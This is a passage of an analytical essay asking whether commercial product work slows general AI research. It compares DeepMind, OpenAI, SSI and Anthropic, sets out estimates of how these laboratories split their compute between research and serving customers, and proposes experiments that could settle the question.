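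All three were remarkable, but today's general-purpose AI owes most to the one from the part of Google closer to its products. DeepMind's most famous systems were narrow, even though its goal was AGI and it had a wealthy parent company. These are only a few results, and the two laboratories also differed in their staff and interests, but the results count against the idea that freedom from customers is enough to keep researchers working on general intelligence.

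Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google DeepMind has since built the Gemini models used in Google's products and is now one of the three leading developers. If product work always slowed general research, the merger should have set the laboratory back. But the merged laboratory also had more staff and far more compute, and Google's executives were afraid of falling behind, so the comparison can't show how product work affected its research.

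OpenAI, which was founded to do research, made the same shift earlier, when it began selling access to its language models in 2020. Its best-known progress towards general AI came afterwards, though by then it had also raised much more money.

Some OpenAI researchers thought the company was putting products ahead of their work. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. This is direct testimony that products can crowd out safety research, but a company may treat research that makes its models more capable very differently. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to delay advertising and other projects to focus on improving ChatGPT, the company's main product.

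When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported. The company's website promised "one goal and one product", according to Fortune (2025), and that product was to be a safe superintelligence.

By July 2026 SSI still had no revenue, but it had a $32 billion valuation and a new investment from Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that "our research is worth scaling" and reports its plan to have ten times the compute within 12 months. So a company can now raise billions without selling anything, at least if its founder is as famous as Sutskever. Outsiders can't judge whether focus has made SSI's research faster, because the company has revealed so little of it.

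SSI may still release a product before it builds superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that he might do so if superintelligence turned out to be far away, or so that people could get used to powerful AI. In August 2026, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* that a product might be close, but the company doesn't seem to have released one as of early December.

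### How laboratories divide their compute

Companies rarely publish how many of their staff work on research and how many on products. Estimates of their spending on compute are better:

| Company and year | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2024. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. The reports listed another $1.8 billion for serving customers. The reported figures came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September, so they include a forecast for the last few months of the year. They leave out what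 Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The even split for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At first sight it supports Goertzel and Voss, because the share for research fell from about three-quarters to a half in one year. But OpenAI's total compute grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. Applying the yearly shares to those totals gives a rough idea of what researchers had:

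0.74 × 386,000 ≈ 285,000 chips

0.50 × 1,743,000 ≈ 870,000 chips

OpenAI's researchers got a smaller share of its chips, but three times as many chips as before. If their share had stayed the same, they would have had about 1.3 million, 1.5 times as many as they got. A company that quadruples its compute every year makes up that difference in a little over three months. Serving customers therefore set the researchers back, but much less than it would at a small firm whose budget never grows.

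OpenAI's products also paid for some of its research. Its revenue in 2024 was around $3.7 billion, which left $1.9 billion after the cost of running the models. That would cover 38% of its compute for research and development if none of it went to salaries or other expenses. Investors paid most of the rest, attracted partly by the company's growing sales.

These figures don't show how much compute goes to basic research, because "research and development" includes training the products. One of those products, the video generator Sora Turbo, could have taken more compute to train than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Epoch AI's estimate for Sora Turbo's final training run ranges from a tenth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4o to twice the highest. OpenAI also presented its work on Sora as a step towards AI that understands the physical world, so it isn't obvious whether to count it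 as product development or general research.

Companies could shift back towards research once AI does more of the work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a leading company that eventually uses about 20% of its compute to serve outside customers, 35% to run experiments and another 20% to generate training data. The forecast assumes that the company values faster research above immediate sales, a choice that would be harder to explain to shareholders if growth were slow.

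### When the product is the general model

Goertzel's clients paid for tools that did one job each. Improving a program that finds patterns in biological data did little for an AI that was learning to play fetch in a virtual world. A company that sells a language model hardly has to choose between general ability and what customers want, because general ability is much of what they pay for. If it makes the model better at reasoning, lawyers and programmers get a better product right away, and the company's own researchers can use the improved model too.

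Anthropic concentrates on coding, a seemingly narrow market, but a better coding product also speeds up the company's own work because AI research involves a great deal of programming. Claude Code, its tool for programmers, launched publicly in mid-2025 and was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

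Mowshowitz (2026) read the document Anthropic had to file before selling shares and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic told investors that its rivals would beat it otherwise. Voss had to choose between a product and AGI research, but on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects each to depend on the other.

Products still take some resources away from general research. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments, and staff have to build apps, handle billing and answer complaints. Customers can also influence what gets built, since a company that earns most from coding has less reason to work on abilities that few people would pay for yet, such as learning gradually on the job. Developers can also train a model on exercises written for particular jobs. This is less limiting than hand-written rules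 because the model may learn something general from the exercises, though it may learn only those jobs.

Voss and Jovanović would reject the comparison. They don't think language models can grow into AGI with minor improvements, so on their view the leading laboratories are all in the trap, making quick progress in the wrong direction. That was a serious argument in 2023, but it is harder to defend now that a language model has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. They could still be right about learning on the job, where the companies have made less progress.

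Separate teams can reduce the remaining conflict. O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, studied 35 attempts by established companies to launch a breakthrough innovation. More than 90% succeeded when the company gave the work to a separate unit that still answered to the same senior managers, compared with only a quarter when the company left the work to its existing departments. Companies may have set up separate units for their most promising ideas, so the structure may not fully explain the difference. A large laboratory can also set up separate units, but a team of 12 is too small to do so. At Novamente, the same few people had to serve the clients and build the AGI.

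### What would settle the question

The cleanest test would be for a funder to choose many similar AGI teams and randomly require some of them to earn part of their budget from customers. After five years, outsiders would test every team's system on tasks none of the teams had seen. The funder could keep total budgets equal across the two groups to measure how much commercial work slows research. Or it could let the commercial teams keep their earnings as extra funding, to see whether the money makes up for any slowdown.

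It would take a lot of teams, because research teams differ so much anyway. Suppose their rates of progress typically vary by 50% around the average, and commercial work slows a team by 25%. A standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting the difference gives:

16 × (50 ÷ 25)² = 64 teams in each group

At Goertzel's budget of $25 million each, 128 teams would cost $3.2 billion, about a third of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. Nobody is likely to spend that much to answer this question.

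A large company could run a cheaper version by randomly choosing some of its researchers to spend three months on product work, then comparing their projects' progress with that of the researchers who weren't chosen. This would measure the effects of lost hours and of switching between tasks. It would not capture how customers change a team's direction over several years, which was Goertzel and Voss's main complaint.

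Researchers could study that without an experiment by comparing teams that narrowly won public grants with teams that narrowly missed them. Funders usually score proposals and pay for those above a cut-off, so the two groups should be about equally good. If the teams that missed out took on commercial work to survive, researchers could follow both groups for ten years and see which built more general systems. The comparison would show what happens when a team has to live on contracts instead of a grant, which is close to the situation Goertzel was in. It wouldn't isolate the effect of divided attention, because the teams without grants might also have less money overall.
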